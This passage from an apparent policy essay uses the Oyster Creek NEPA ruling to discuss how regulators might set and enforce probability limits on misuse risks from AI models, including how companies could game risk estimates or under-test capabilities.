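Three years after the Diablo Canyon ruling, the Third Circuit reached a different result. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before letting it run for another 20 years. Judge Roth (2009) ruled for the NRC in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, mainly because renewing a licence wouldn't be a close enough cause of any damage from an attack. The attack would need a criminal to carry it out and other agencies to fail to stop it, and the NRC doesn't control the airspace.

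Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a split between the courts. They agreed more about quantifying risk than about causation. Roth agreed that a "mere assertion of unquantifiability" doesn't excuse an agency from studying a risk. But she required the challenger to show that the agency could do a more meaningful analysis, and New Jersey hadn't shown this.

That burden would matter a great deal if courts applied it to AI, because the people who want a risk studied usually have less information than the company or agency that would have to study it. New Jersey didn't have the NRC's security files, and a campaign group doesn't have an AI company's test results or its records of blocked requests. Published models such as Righetti's might help a challenger show that a fuller analysis is possible.

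Roth also relied on the NRC's earlier finding that the risk from sabotage was "small", although the agency had said in the same passage that it couldn't accurately quantify the threat. The NRC reasoned that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident, which limits the harm but not the probability. If a severe accident had a yearly chance of one in 10,000 and sabotage one in 1,000, the expected harm from sabotage would be ten times as large, even with identical releases. The NRC said it did not reasonably expect sabotage, so it was still relying on a judgment of probability.

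Roth borrowed a rough test of likelihood from tort law to decide what counts as a cause. Under that test, people can be responsible for a crime they made possible if they created a temptation to which "a recognizable percentage of humanity is likely to yield", or created one where unusually vicious people are likely to be. Roth found that New Jersey had shown neither. She also cited an earlier ruling that fertiliser manufacturers were not responsible for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

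An AI company would no doubt like to be treated as a fertiliser manufacturer. On the first part of the test, that comparison helps the company more with epidemics than with fraud, because hardly anyone would call Righetti's rates of intent a recognisable percentage, while far more people are tempted to commit fraud. A court might still distinguish a sack of fertiliser from a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks. Roth's ruling was about environmental studies, so it doesn't settle who pays after an attack.

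### What a figure adds and what it invites

These rules and rulings show that regulators can work without a probability of attack. Whether having one would help depends on what they want to use it for.

Comparing different risks is the easiest case. A government dividing money between flood defences and protection against cyberattacks needs a common scale, and Britain's broad probability bands provide one once somebody corrects for the different time periods. An error of a factor of two seldom matters here, and no company gains or loses a licence because of it.

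Figures also make assumptions easier to audit. Readers can find Righetti's mistake about plots against US presidents because he printed the numbers behind it. If he had written only that such plots were "uncommon", readers would have had nothing to check. Similarly, if a company's report to the EU estimates "three attempts a year, each with a 2% chance", an official can ask where the three came from instead of having to ask what "unlikely" means.

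Enforcing a limit is much harder. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of an epidemic of at most 0.5%, and an honest estimate for a model would be 1%, the product of five uncertain factors. If the company lowers each factor by a quarter, the estimate falls to 0.24% and the model passes. Each change would be well within the range specialists consider plausible, and an inspector would have to overturn three of the five to bring the estimate back above the limit. If a nuclear operator understated how often its pumps fail, an inspector could find the error in its maintenance records, but no such records exist for people who might start an epidemic.

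A figure below the limit can also end an inquiry too early. Once the company has its 0.24% estimate, its managers have little reason to look for routes to an attack that the five factors leave out, and the regulator may feel it has no grounds to ask about them.

Companies can manipulate capability tiers as well, for example by testing a model half-heartedly so that it seems less capable. The EU code lists this among the uncertainties that the safety margin must cover. But a regulator with access to the model can check the result by repeating the test in a few weeks, which it can't do for a company's guess about how many people want to attack.

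A regulator could keep some of the benefits of a numerical limit by dividing the work as the NRC does for sabotage. The regulator would set the assumptions about attackers, including how many people try each year and how skilled they are. Each company would have to show by testing how much its model helps such people and how many of them its safeguards stop. The regulator's assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the risk estimate wouldn't be a reliable forecast. But no company could pass by assuming fewer attackers than its competitors, and if police found that attempts were twice as common as assumed, officials could change that one assumption and recalculate the estimate for every model.
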